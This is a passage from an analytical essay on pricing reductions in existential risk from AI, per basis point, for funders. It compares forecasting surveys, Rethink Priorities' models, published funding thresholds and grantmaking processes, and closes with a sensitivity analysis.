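The question fixes the date of AGI so that forecasters don't treat the method's absence as a sign that AGI never arrives. Whether the method exists is left to chance so that they don't treat its existence as a sign that alignment is easy or that developers are careful. Forecasters can expect developers to respond as they normally would, including by ignoring the method or building more capable systems. The answer therefore already accounts for adoption, and an estimator should not multiply it by the probability of adoption. That multiplication would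 be necessary if forecasters had been asked to assume that every developer uses the method.

Forecasters should also know how much money the grant provides, when the work starts, and whether other funders would pay for it otherwise. It helps to ask for the chance of the milestone with the grant and without it, because asking "How much would the grant help?" can lead people to assume that it would.

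The question should also define catastrophe, since McCaslin and colleagues' definition would exclude a takeover that left millions of people alive but powerless. Forecasters should be able to enter probabilities well below 1%, and questions about a reduction in risk should specify whether it is relative or in percentage points.

### Checking the answers

Each person's answers have to be consistent with one another, and McCaslin and colleagues checked part of this automatically. The survey asked forecasters to revise their answers if P(c) × P(U|c) was larger than P(U), which happened often at first. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 10% can't also give a 60% chance that a method fails and a 20% risk if it does, because those two numbers alone imply a risk of at least 12%.

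The check catches only impossible answers. If the same person lowered the 20% to 16%, the answers would pass, but they would imply a risk of just 1% if the method succeeds, which the person may not believe. An estimator should ask for the risk in both cases, or at least show people the number their other answers imply.

When answers conflict, people also have to decide which to change. One respondent to the 2020 forum questions had given several forecasts about economic growth and AI catastrophe. His intuition for the last one was 41%, but his other answers implied 47.6%, so he entered that. Another reader objected that the order of the questions was accidental and therefore no reason to trust the earlier answers more. He recommended adjusting all the answers until they were consistent and as close as possible to what the person believed. This seems right, particularly when estimating a small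 difference between two of the answers.

The effects of separate milestones don't simply add up, because two methods may prevent some of the same catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask its sceptics and concerned participants how their questions were correlated, and lists this as a problem for future work. In the conditional trees study, each superforecaster gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events. These had to add up to 100%, and the form showed the overall risk they implied. Few people will do this for more than a handful of milestones.

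Averages can be incoherent even when every individual passes the checks. One question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel or the internet by 2030. The superforecasters gave this a 16% chance on average, with an average relative risk of 13.4. Multiplying the two gives 2.1, so this event alone would account for more than twice the total risk. A single forecaster caused this result. That person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, if it happened. The others thought the event much more likely, but most would have changed their forecasts very little. An estimator should avoid this problem by calculating each person's difference in risk before averaging, and should report the range of those differences.

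Asking the same people again some weeks later also helps. The superforecasters' average risk of extinction was 0.25% in the main survey and 0.94% in the later one about combinations, partly because two of them had raised their forecasts about fourfold. That increase is more than 20 times the gap between 0.25% and the 0.28% implied for a world with aligned AGI. If a group's baseline moves this much between surveys, the apparent effect of the milestone could easily be noise.

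## Comparing the result with other uses of the money

A figure in basis points is enough for choosing between two safety projects. A donor who could buy malaria nets instead also needs to know what a basis point is worth in lives or healthy years. That depends on whose lives count, how long civilisation would last if it survived, and how willing the donor is to fund a project that will probably achieve nothing.

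### What a basis point is worth

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that malaria nets and similar health programmes save a life for about $4,500. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so lowering its probability by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives with nets would cost $3.6 billion, assuming the price didn't rise. Research that costs less than this per basis point saves more lives per dollar in expectation than nets do, even if we count only people alive today.

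The table repeats the calculation for larger futures, assuming 10 billion lives per century.

| Whose lives count | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Lives saved per basis point | Price per basis point that matches nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 800,000 | $3.6 billion |
| Everyone, if each later century carries a 20% risk of extinction | 50 billion | 5 million | $23 billion |
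| Everyone in the next 1,000 years, with no later risk | 100 billion | 10 million | $45 billion |
| Everyone in Bostrom's future of 10¹⁶ lives | 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion | $4,500 trillion |

The second row follows from a short formula. If each century of survival is worth v and every later century carries a risk r, lowering this century's risk by Δ is worth Δ × v ÷ r. At a 20% risk, surviving this century leads to five centuries of value on average. If the risk instead fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the average would be 1,000 centuries, and the same one-basis-point reduction would be worth 200 times as much. People who expect such a fall call the present a "time of perils".

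High risk alone doesn't make the work more valuable. Suppose every century, including this one, carries the same risk r, and each century is worth v. Surviving this century is then worth v ÷ r, so removing a share f of this century's risk is worth f × r × v ÷ r, or f × v, whatever r is. A 1% relative reduction is worth 1% of the value of one century. The enormous values in arguments about existential risk come from expecting later centuries to be safe.

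The first row also needs adjusting. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* calculates that if everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose an average of 32.5 years of life. If a child saved by a net gains 60 years, counting years instead of lives lowers the break-even price from $3.6 billion to about $2 billion. The row doesn't apply to a takeover that left people alive but powerless.

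*Prioritizing x-risks* estimates that work on AI risk saves a present life for $375, or $300 million per basis point of risk reduction. This is 12 times as cost-effective as bed nets but about the same as animal welfare work, which costs $450 for the equivalent of a human life. The post therefore argues that anyone who strongly favours existential risk over other causes may have either to care about future people or to defend disputable claims about how easily work can lower the risk or how much animals matter.

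Some people doubt that present work can affect the distant future much, even if that future is large. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* notes that the measurable effects of health programmes fade to nothing over time, and suggests that the effects of work on extinction risk will too. But extinction is permanent, so the benefit of preventing it would fade only if something else ended civilisation anyway, or if other intelligent beings would have taken humanity's place.

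### Rethink Priorities' 2023 model

In 2017, the Oxford Prioritisation Project tried to compare charities across causes with quantitative models. The research organisation Rethink Priorities made a larger attempt in 2023, releasing a tool that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It gives results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

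The tool runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 samples. For a project on existential risk, each sample goes through these steps:

- It draws the inputs, such as the project's cost and the yearly risk of extinction, from ranges that the user can change.
- It decides at random whether the project works, does nothing or backfires.
- It decides at random whether a catastrophe happens in the coming decades, with and without the project.
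- If the project made the difference, it adds or subtracts the years of human life at stake, up to a default limit of 1,000 years from now.

The default inputs include an "AI misalignment megaproject" that costs billions of dollars and has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is harmful. The harm would be 30% as large as the benefit.

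In the Rethink Priorities discussion, one user thought that $8 billion should buy a better chance of success. A member of the team replied that alignment might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money wasn't needed. They added that even if the difficulty was somewhere in between, it would be hard to get developers to adopt a solution. But the team agreed with another user that it was odd to give the megaproject a lower chance of success than a small project on the same problem.

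With the defaults, one user's run gave the megaproject an average of 154 DALYs per $1,000. Charities that just meet the standard of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, averaged 21, and campaigns for chicken welfare averaged 719. The megaproject made no difference in more than 99.6% of the samples, partly because most of them contained no catastrophe to prevent. Leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of results lowered its average from 154 to 27, so those results accounted for more than four-fifths of the value.

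The problem gets worse when users remove the 1,000-year limit. In the model, humanity eventually spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of the speed. Doubling the speed makes the population eight times as large. Rethink Priorities found that the expansion speed and the time until extinction affected the results more than anything else, and that a project's average could switch between positive and negative from one run to the next. The averages stabilized only after billions of samples.

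A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post explained why. If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, a run of 150,000 samples will contain about 1.5 such cases on average, and 22% of runs will contain none. The result then depends on how large the future happens to be in one or two samples. If the project backfired in one of those samples, the whole average may be negative.

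The commenter's solution was to calculate the project's effect on the probability of extinction separately, estimate the average value of the future with its own simulation, and multiply the two. This removes most of the noise, but the result still depends on extreme futures because they determine the average.

Multiplying the project's average effect on risk by the average value of the future also assumes that the two are independent. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1,000, and a project averts a catastrophe in 70% of the cases where it changes the outcome and causes one in the other 30%. If the project's effect is independent of the future's value, its average value in those cases is 0.4 × 500.5, or about 200. But if all the harm occurs in worlds with large futures, the average is about −100. The 2023 model draws every input independently, and its makers warned that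 a correlation like this could reverse their results.

They also told users to put very little trust in the default values, because the team could not agree on them. The 1,000-year limit, for example, was a compromise. One user thought it was far too short for people who value the long-term future and several times too long for people who don't. Another believed the tool undervalued the future by a factor of more than 10²⁰ because it left out digital minds and advanced technology.

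### Checking the price that the defaults imply

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* cites the same defaults as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and gives the price as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. These numbers don't match, because a reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, which makes the price $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

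The error is in the risk reduction. Dividing $8 billion by $1.6 million per basis point gives 5,000 basis points, or 50 percentage points, and the upper figures give the same result. The price is therefore based on the stated budget but a far larger reduction than 0.6%. Somebody probably rounded 0.6% to 0.5% and then entered it as 0.5 instead of 0.005.

Even $133 million may be too low. With the default odds, the expected reduction in risk is 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.65% of the reduction from a successful project. A successful project would therefore have to lower the risk by 36 percentage points to give an expected reduction of 60 basis points (0.6%). A user of the tool quoted a default in which success lowers the absolute risk by only 0.1 to 5 percentage points, but did not name the project. The 0.6% might also be a relative reduction, since Rethink Priorities measures effectiveness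 as a proportional cut in yearly risk.

| How to read the defaults | Expected reduction, in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| The published price | 5,000 | $1.6 million to $4 million |
| 0.6 percentage points | 60 | $133 million to $333 million |
| 0.6% of a 25% baseline | 15 | $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion |
| Success removes 5 percentage points | 8 | $1 billion to $2.4 billion |
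| Success removes 0.1 percentage points | 0.16 | $49 billion to $121 billion |

The prices in the first four rows are below $3.6 billion, the amount at which nets save as many people alive today. In the last row, nets are at least 13 times as good. The default values are placeholders, so none of these prices is evidence about alignment research. But the $1.6 million figure is still a poor benchmark, because it is about 80 times too low even on the most generous correct reading.

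### Donors who dislike long shots

Comparing averages assumes that donors are risk-neutral, valuing a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives as much as saving ten for certain, but many are not. A companion analysis to the 2023 model, which counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, tested how much attitudes to risk affect the comparison.

Two of its hypothetical projects each lowered the risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which made them about ten times as cost-effective as nets. Each had a 90% chance of having some effect, but if it did, the first had a 10% chance of raising the risk and the second had a 45% chance. The second project was worse than doing nothing for a donor with even a slight aversion to wasting money or doing harm, while the first remained worthwhile if that aversion was small to moderate.

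A donor can instead be averse to terrible outcomes for the world, whoever causes them. This makes preventing extinction more attractive relative to other causes, because extinction is among the worst outcomes. It seems a better reason for caution than wanting to avoid a failed grant. A donor's record doesn't matter to the people affected by a catastrophe, and a large funder can support many long shots and expect a few to succeed.

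### The 2026 Cross-Cause Fund

In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a new model to divide donations among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The model estimates the distribution of each existing fund's possible effects in six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years away. It then scores the funds under 14 worldviews, which differ in how they value animals, the future and risk.

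Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains how the model turns the scores into a budget. The model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, and each fund becomes less cost-effective as it receives more money. Six methods for reaching a compromise between the worldviews each produce an allocation, and the final allocation is a weighted average of the six.

The weight a worldview gives to the most distant period can decide how it ranks work on AI risk. The model assumes a time of perils, so most of the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe comes more than 500 years from now. That benefit is enormous at any weight clearly above zero and disappears at zero. Five of the worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, ignore everything beyond 100 years. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, said the team assumed a time of perils partly because many people in the field believe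 in it and partly to keep the calculation manageable. She called the lack of other risk patterns a weakness.

Some worldviews also discount very good outcomes, giving less and less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile. This could decide how alignment research compares with other projects. The 2023 megaproject had a 1.9% chance of a good effect (2.7% × 70%), so all of its benefits would fall in the top 2.5% of results and lose much of their weight. A project with a 10% chance of a smaller benefit would keep most of its value, even if both projects had the same average benefit.

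The model discounts the cost-effectiveness of everything except AI work by 40%, because AI might make present work on other causes irrelevant. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities chose this figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. A commenter was sceptical that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare projects, given how fast AI is progressing. Davis answered that raising the discount to 90% would move little money to AI and would probably lower the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear war.

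The model also requires dividing the total risk of extinction among AI, biological and nuclear causes. Rethink Priorities considers that division uncertain and says that small changes to it can shift significant parts of the budget. The same is true of how much a given project can reduce each risk, so the model still needs the estimates that earlier sections tried to build. It also needs the full range of a project's effects, including the chance of harm, because an average in basis points isn't enough to calculate a score.

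### Alignment work and animal welfare

Another 2026 model compares two kinds of AI work: research on alignment in general, and research on making an aligned superintelligence treat animals well. It assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the cost of solving the problem. Its main inputs, mostly set by intuition, are:

- Solving alignment costs between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and people have a 12% chance of spending enough to solve it.
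- The animal problem costs 3 to 30 times less, and almost nobody has spent anything on it yet.
- A dollar spent on the animal problem leads to a total of $1 to $10 of work on it, because early work attracts more people.
- There is a 70% chance that an aligned AI would be good for animals anyway.

Work on the animal problem matters only if alignment succeeds and the result would otherwise be bad for animals. With these inputs, the chance of that is 0.12 × 0.3, or 3.6%. Even so, a dollar spent on the animal problem makes 1.7 times as much progress as a dollar spent on alignment, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. For animals alone, it does 2.7 times as much good as a dollar spent on alignment. But if early work attracts nobody else, general alignment research does 1.5 times as much good for animals as work on the animal problem.

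The cost of solving alignment ranges over a factor of 1,000, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the model uses only the relative cost of the two problems. Comparing two similar projects can therefore be much easier than estimating the cost of either. The most uncertain remaining input is how bad a future with an aligned AI could be for animals. The model sets this harm at 1% to 10% of the value of a good outcome, though according to its description, a future full of suffering wild animals could justify a figure of 100 times or more. Someone who accepted that higher figure would not want to treat every future with an aligned AI as a success.

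### What a government could justify spending

Governments often compare projects by the value they place on preventing a death. Jones applies this method to AI. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $90,000. If the risk would arrive over the next two decades, a year's GDP spread over those 20 years is 5% of GDP a year.

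That calculation assumes the money removes the whole risk. The full model instead uses the curve from the first section, which has diminishing returns and an assumed effectiveness of spending. Jones finds that most of the scenarios and combinations of inputs justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations.

If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk by one basis point is worth $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for the whole United States. Spending 1% of GDP costs about $900 per person, so each year's spending must lower the risk by at least 0.9 basis points to be worth it. At the prices in the previous sections, even $1 billion would lower the risk by far more than that. But those prices are for budgets hundreds of times smaller than 1% of GDP, and nobody knows how quickly returns would diminish.

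Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 0.7% a year over two decades. The value-of-life calculation therefore justifies about eight times as much as the country's response to Covid-19 does.

Neither benchmark involves extinction. Using them means assuming that the death of everyone is exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths. People who think extinction is worse, because it also prevents everything humanity might have gone on to do, would want to spend more.

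A more serious problem for a donor is that the same reasoning supports any cheap way of saving lives. At $10 million per life, nets that save a life for $4,500 are worth more than 2,000 times their cost. An AI programme that cost $100 billion per basis point would also pass the US government's test, since a basis point is worth $340 billion. But that $100 billion would save an expected 800,000 people now alive, while the same amount spent on nets would save 22 million if the cost per life stayed the same. That much could never be spent on nets, but this limit doesn't affect a donor with a few million dollars.

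*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* makes the same point about headphones. Its author valued a good pair at $6,000 or more, but saw no reason to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500.

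## Setting a price: what funders say they would pay

A donor who has chosen to work on existential risk still needs a price, meaning the most they would pay to lower the risk by one basis point. Published prices run from about $5 million to more than $300 billion. Much of this gap comes from people answering different questions, which *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* separates:

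- The value of a basis point is what the lives it saves are worth, at the amount someone would pay for a life if there were no cheaper way to save one.
- The health benchmark is what it would cost to save the same number of lives through the best global health programmes, at about $5,000 each.
- The cutoff price is the most a funder should pay, given how much money it has and what other projects on existential risk cost.

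Only the cutoff price helps a funder choose between alignment projects. Suppose a team asks for $10 million to lower the risk by a tenth of a basis point, which is $100 million per basis point. This is a bargain when judged by the US government's value of a life or the price of malaria nets, as in the previous section. But if other safety projects cost $5.4 million per basis point, the same $10 million would lower the risk by about 1.9 basis points, more than 18 times as much. Nuño Sempere, who wrote *Thresholds*, suspects that confusing these questions has inflated the valuations of projects aimed at the long-term future.

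### The published prices

| Source | Price per basis point | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's value of a life, for the United States | $340 billion | Value |
| Sempere's 2021 forum answer | Over $70 billion | Health benchmark, counting future people |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $20 billion | Cost of a very large fallback project |
| Another 2021 forum answer | $3.5 billion | Health benchmark, counting people alive today |
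| Sempere's upper threshold | $3 billion | Upper limit on the cutoff price |
| Linch, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | Cutoff price |
| Sempere's lower threshold | $5.4 million | Lower limit on the cutoff price |

Prices that count future people can be almost any size, depending on the assumptions. Sempere got the $70 billion by valuing each year of civilisation at $5,000 for each of 7 billion people and discounting the future by 5% a year. This makes the whole future worth $700 trillion, and a basis point is worth a ten-thousandth of that. With 10 billion people, $10,000 each and a discount rate of 0.01%, the same formula gives $100 trillion per basis point.

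Linch's range was mostly a judgment about which grants funders should accept. Linch was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point if the estimate was robust, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity was time-sensitive. At $1 billion, Linch leaned against funding the work now but favoured research and seed money, because richer donors might arrive later. Linch started from a project that people had become willing to fund over a few years, although the evidence had changed little. In 2022 Linch called the numbers off-the-cuff and saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them.

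The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, based its figure on how much good its last dollar would do. It should fund anything that does more good per dollar than that and save the rest of its money. In a January 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said it had looked for one project that could absorb a huge sum without its returns falling much. It chose research to speed up vaccines and antivirals for new diseases. AI safety was too small a field to absorb that much. The estimate was $200 trillion per world saved, and dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point.

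Cotra meant this to be conservative and thought AI work was more cost-effective. The figure is therefore the most Open Philanthropy should have paid for alignment research in 2021, not evidence of what such research costs. *Thresholds* suggests it was a bar for beating global development spending. But saving 800,000 people alive today for $20 billion works out to $25,000 each, about five times the price of saving a life with bed nets, so the project beats that spending only if future generations count.

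### Sempere's two thresholds

The lower threshold is what funders of existential-risk work would pay per basis point if they spent all their money and eliminated the risk. Sempere puts their capital at $3 billion to $15 billion and the total risk, over roughly a century, at 7% to 30%. Dividing $6.7 billion by 1,450 basis points (a 14.5% risk), both near the middle of their ranges, gives about $4.6 million per basis point. Sempere's simulation gives a median of $4.2 million and a mean of $5.4 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He recommends enthusiastically funding any project cheaper than this threshold.

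Updating the calculation for 2026 requires new inputs. The median estimate in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders was a 25% risk from all causes. The capital is harder to estimate, largely because it depends on how much people who became rich from AI will give. The table shows the price for several combinations of these inputs.

| Capital | 25% risk | 10% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
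| $3 billion | $1.2 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| $15 billion | $6 million | $15 million | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $20 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $40 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

If Sempere's range for capital still holds, the survey's median implies a price of $1.2 million to $6 million per basis point. If the capital has grown to between $15 billion and $50 billion, the price is $6 million to $20 million. Someone who thinks the risk is low gets a higher price, because the same money is spread over fewer basis points. But by their estimate, a project that removes 1% of the risk also removes fewer basis points, so the higher price doesn't make safety work a better purchase for them.

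The true cutoff is probably well above these prices, because they are averages and a sensible funder buys the cheapest reductions first. If the cost of each successive basis point rises steadily from zero, the last one costs twice the average, so a funder with an average of $5.4 million per basis point should pay up to $10.8 million for one. The money may also run out while most of the risk remains. If it can remove only a tenth of the risk, the average rises to $54 million. At Linch's prices, $15 billion would lower the risk by only 0.15 to 1.5 percentage points, so Linch and Sempere disagree mainly about how much risk the money can remove.

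Sempere would reject any project that costs more per basis point than the upper threshold, which is based on an imagined "mega Manhattan project". This project employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, pays them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 32 million people, 16 years and $63,000 a year, which gives a total cost of about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion per basis point. The simulation also gives a median of $3.2 billion, with a mean of $6.6 billion and a range of $400 million to $23 billion.

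That rule seems too strict. It assumes that catastrophe is certain without the project. If the risk were 25%, the same effort would cost $12.6 billion per basis point. Open Philanthropy's vaccine research, at $20 billion, would fail the test, although the funder considered it a reasonable use of its last dollar. Sempere accepts that a limit on what humanity could do together doesn't strictly apply to a small donor. He still treats a higher price as a warning of gross inefficiency, because it means the approach could not solve the problem even with the whole world's help.

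### Asking people to compare grants

Funders can also rank projects without using basis points. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers whose judgment he trusted to estimate how much difference each of nine grants had made. They used an app to compare the grants in pairs, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. They also used a tree of comparisons that led up to a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Each person then gave a best guess, and most joined an hour-long discussion before revising it.

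Researchers' own estimates were often inconsistent. Five researchers used both methods on all nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 cases the same researcher's two 90% intervals didn't overlap. Most thought that one or two grants accounted for most of the value. One researcher attributed 71% of the total value to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, by the group now called GovAI.

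The final estimates, made after the discussion, agreed better, and all six researchers' intervals for the Oxford grant overlapped. In units where all nine grants add up to about 100, the narrowest interval ran from 48 to 90. The widest ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other. Another went as low as −16, so that researcher thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since social pressure could also have caused it.

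Some participants also estimated how much a year of Christiano's work lowers existential risk, and one answered 0.03%. If that is an absolute reduction, it equals 300 microdooms, or 750 times what the dollar benchmark implies for an average researcher-year. Funders can compare grants with each other without resolving this difference.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* used a different unit, one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. Fifty people with experience in alignment or grantmaking compared the value of that researcher with other things, including $1 million for a good grantmaker. The median answer implied that an extra researcher was worth $125,000. At $5.4 million per basis point, a researcher would need to avert 2.3 microdooms to justify that sum, before counting their later salary. At $100 million per basis point, they would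 need to avert 0.13.

One commenter on the survey found it implausible that a five-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy was worth only $8.1 million to a good grantmaker, or the same as 32.5 people making explanatory videos. Another thought that 32.5 good video makers might well improve policy by that much, and that the question was too vague to settle. The survey at least showed people what their answers implied, and several then disagreed with the results.

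A commenter familiar with MATS's costs pointed out that the survey's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. This doesn't show that MATS deserved more money, because the survey asked about a typical graduate, and a critic replied that the next person admitted would usually be worse. Other people had also paid for much of the graduate's earlier training.

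### How funders decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn and others on grants, collects numbers from its evaluators but doesn't convert them into basis points. Each evaluator states how valuable further money for each applicant would be, and an algorithm lets the evaluators take turns allocating funds (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). If an evaluator values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar, any further money for A at 4, and money for group B at 6, the evaluator's first $100,000 goes to A and the next dollars go to B. Tallinn also states how much he values deferring to each evaluator.

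In 2025, twelve evaluators in three tracks recommended $34.3 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). At $5.4 million per basis point, that money would need to lower the risk by 6.4 basis points. The tracks' allocations differed widely:

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
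| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 |

These gaps probably exaggerate the disagreement, because once one evaluator has funded a group, the others may see less need to fund it. The tracks also had different aims. The process lets a group get a large grant when a few evaluators strongly support it, without convincing a majority. The announcement lists the amounts but not the value estimates behind them, so outsiders can't tell what reduction in risk, if any, the evaluators had in mind.

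The Long-Term Future Fund spends about an hour on each grant, according to *Thresholds*. An hour is enough to check an applicant's record and plans, but not to model how the work would reduce risk. Sempere's experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including the organiser's time. He estimated that evaluating every grant in the effective altruism community this way would take the equivalent of half to two full-time staff, assuming 300 to 1,000 grants a year.

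Coefficient Giving is much larger, and it has not published its internal estimates for individual alignment grants or its current price per basis point for AI safety, if it has one. The best recent account of its decisions comes from Cotra, who took over its technical AI safety grants in late 2023 and later moved to METR. In an interview with Wiblin, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026), Cotra said that a fairly junior employee usually finds a project and makes the case for it to a manager, and that the proposal then passes through two to four layers of approval.

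Cotra told 80,000 Hours that most grant decisions in technical safety between 2015 and 2022 relied on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. After the collapse of FTX left many researchers without promised funding, Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, with little time to examine any of them. That experience led Cotra to want a fuller explanation of how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover.

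People inside the organisation objected that such explanations take months, during which less money goes out, and that reasonable people would still disagree afterwards, so the funder would divide its money among several approaches anyway. Cotra had some sympathy for this but thought working out the explanations improves the details of a decision, partly because a funder who understands the research can help applicants design better projects. Cotra tried the approach on tests of what AI agents can do, publishing detailed criteria and awarding $25 million. Cotra was fairly happy with the result, but acknowledged that a sceptic could say the team should have put in far less effort and funded twice as much work across ten areas.

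### Should these numbers steer grants?

Open Philanthropy's leaders long resisted letting one estimate decide everything. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky, who led the organisation, warned against basing all its work on "one weird number" that could have been different. The organisation planned to divide its money into parts based on different assumptions. By 2021, according to Cotra, staff were estimating the cost-effectiveness of perhaps 10 or 20 types of grant, in whatever unit suited each. They then debated qualities that the estimates left out, such as how soon they would learn whether a project was working and how easily they might be fooling themselves. Grants that did badly on those qualities needed a better cost-effectiveness estimate.

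An explicit estimate has the advantage that other people can check it. Alongside the comparison experiment, Sempere made a quick estimate for GovAI, using these inputs:

- a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030
- a 30% chance that it happens in Britain, given that someone builds it
- a 90% chance that DeepMind is the developer, given that it happens in Britain
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI

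The published estimate is 8.1 basis points, but 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 is 16.2 basis points. Sempere seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%, which the five-point rise already takes into account. The published estimate from a version with ranges for the inputs is 52 basis points, but those ranges give an average of about 5.2, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. With both corrections, using ranges cuts the estimate by two-thirds, rather than multiplying it by six as the published figures imply.

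Sempere then used Linch's price to value GovAI's effect at $7.2 billion to $72 billion, this time assuming a reduction of 72 basis points. At 5.2 basis points and the lower threshold of $5.4 million, the value is $28 million, at least 250 times less. GovAI might still be a good grant, but that would depend on its budget and on the five-point improvement, which Sempere based mainly on its founder's senior job at DeepMind. Readers can find these problems because the steps are public, unlike those of the researcher who gave the Oxford grant 71% of the total value.

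I think the most serious objection is that a price can simply restate a grantmaker's intuition. One person who answered Linch's question demonstrated this deliberately, starting from another writer's guess that the Long-Term Future Fund does 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants. At $4,250 per life saved and 800,000 lives per basis point, that guess implies a price of $34 million to $340 million per basis point. The respondent warned that this was the wrong way to work out the cost. The result contains no information about how the fund's grants reduce risk, so it isn't independent support for Linch's range, even though it looks like it.

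The problem gets worse when people reuse the range. Linch worried in 2022 that others would base large decisions on it. By then Sempere had used it to value GovAI, and *Thresholds* mentions a private document that works back from it to price everything in effective altruism. A funder who finds three matching prices should check whether they share a source before counting them as separate evidence.

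Some of these problems affect comparisons between grants less. If a funder decides that the future is half as valuable as it thought, the price it would pay per basis point may change, but its ranking of two similar alignment grants probably won't. To decide whether either grant is worth making, though, the funder needs at least a rough cutoff price. Given the present uncertainty, I would use the cutoff to reject a project whose estimated price per basis point is 100 times higher, but not one whose estimated price is only twice as high.

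How much effort to spend on an estimate depends on the size of the grant. Linch would in principle pay $100,000 to lower the risk by a thousandth of a basis point, the same rate as $100 million per basis point, but doubted that anyone could estimate an effect that small robustly. On a grant that size, the evaluator's time would also be a noticeable part of the cost. Sempere came to favour quick comparisons for small decisions and explicit models for important ones.

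## Testing how far the answer depends on the assumptions

A funder with a cutoff price needs to know whether a project would still meet it if some inputs to the estimate were wrong. An estimator can check by doing the calculation once, then changing the inputs and seeing how much the answer changes.

### One estimate, changed one input at a time

Suppose a programme spends $20 million on the 100 researcher-years in the example from the section on difficulty, which added 6.6 basis points to the chance of a working solution. Suppose also that developers have a 50% chance of adopting the solution, that the baseline risk is 25%, and that the solution removes half of it. The fall in risk is

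ΔR = 0.00066 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.000041

or 0.41 basis points, which makes the price about $49 million per basis point. The table changes one input at a time. Its last column gives the value at which the price would reach $100 million, the lower end of Linch's range.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Cost per basis point | Value at which the cost is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 25% | 0.25% | $4.9 billion | 12% |
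| Stock at the deadline | 20,000 | 200,000 | $490 million | 41,000 |
| Stock at the deadline | 20,000 | 8,000 | $20 million | 41,000 |
| Adoption probability | 50% | 10% | $244 million | 24% |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | 10% | $244 million | 24% |
| Cost of a researcher-year | $200,000 | $400,000 | $98 million | $410,000 |
| Upper limit on difficulty | 10 million | 10 billion | $93 million | 29 billion |

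The baseline risk matters most, but only because people disagree about it so much. Halving any one of the baseline, the adoption probability or the share removed doubles the price. But the median AI safety leader put the baseline at 25%, a hundred times the 0.25% average among superforecasters in the conditional trees study, and few people would disagree that much about adoption. The stock at the deadline matters second most, since it could be 8,000 if powerful AI arrives very soon, or 200,000 if AI systems do most of the research. The upper limit on difficulty again has only a modest effect, since raising it a thousandfold less than doubles the price.

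The last column is more useful for a funder with a cutoff of $100 million, because the funder only needs to know whether the baseline is above 12%, not whether it is 20% or 30%.

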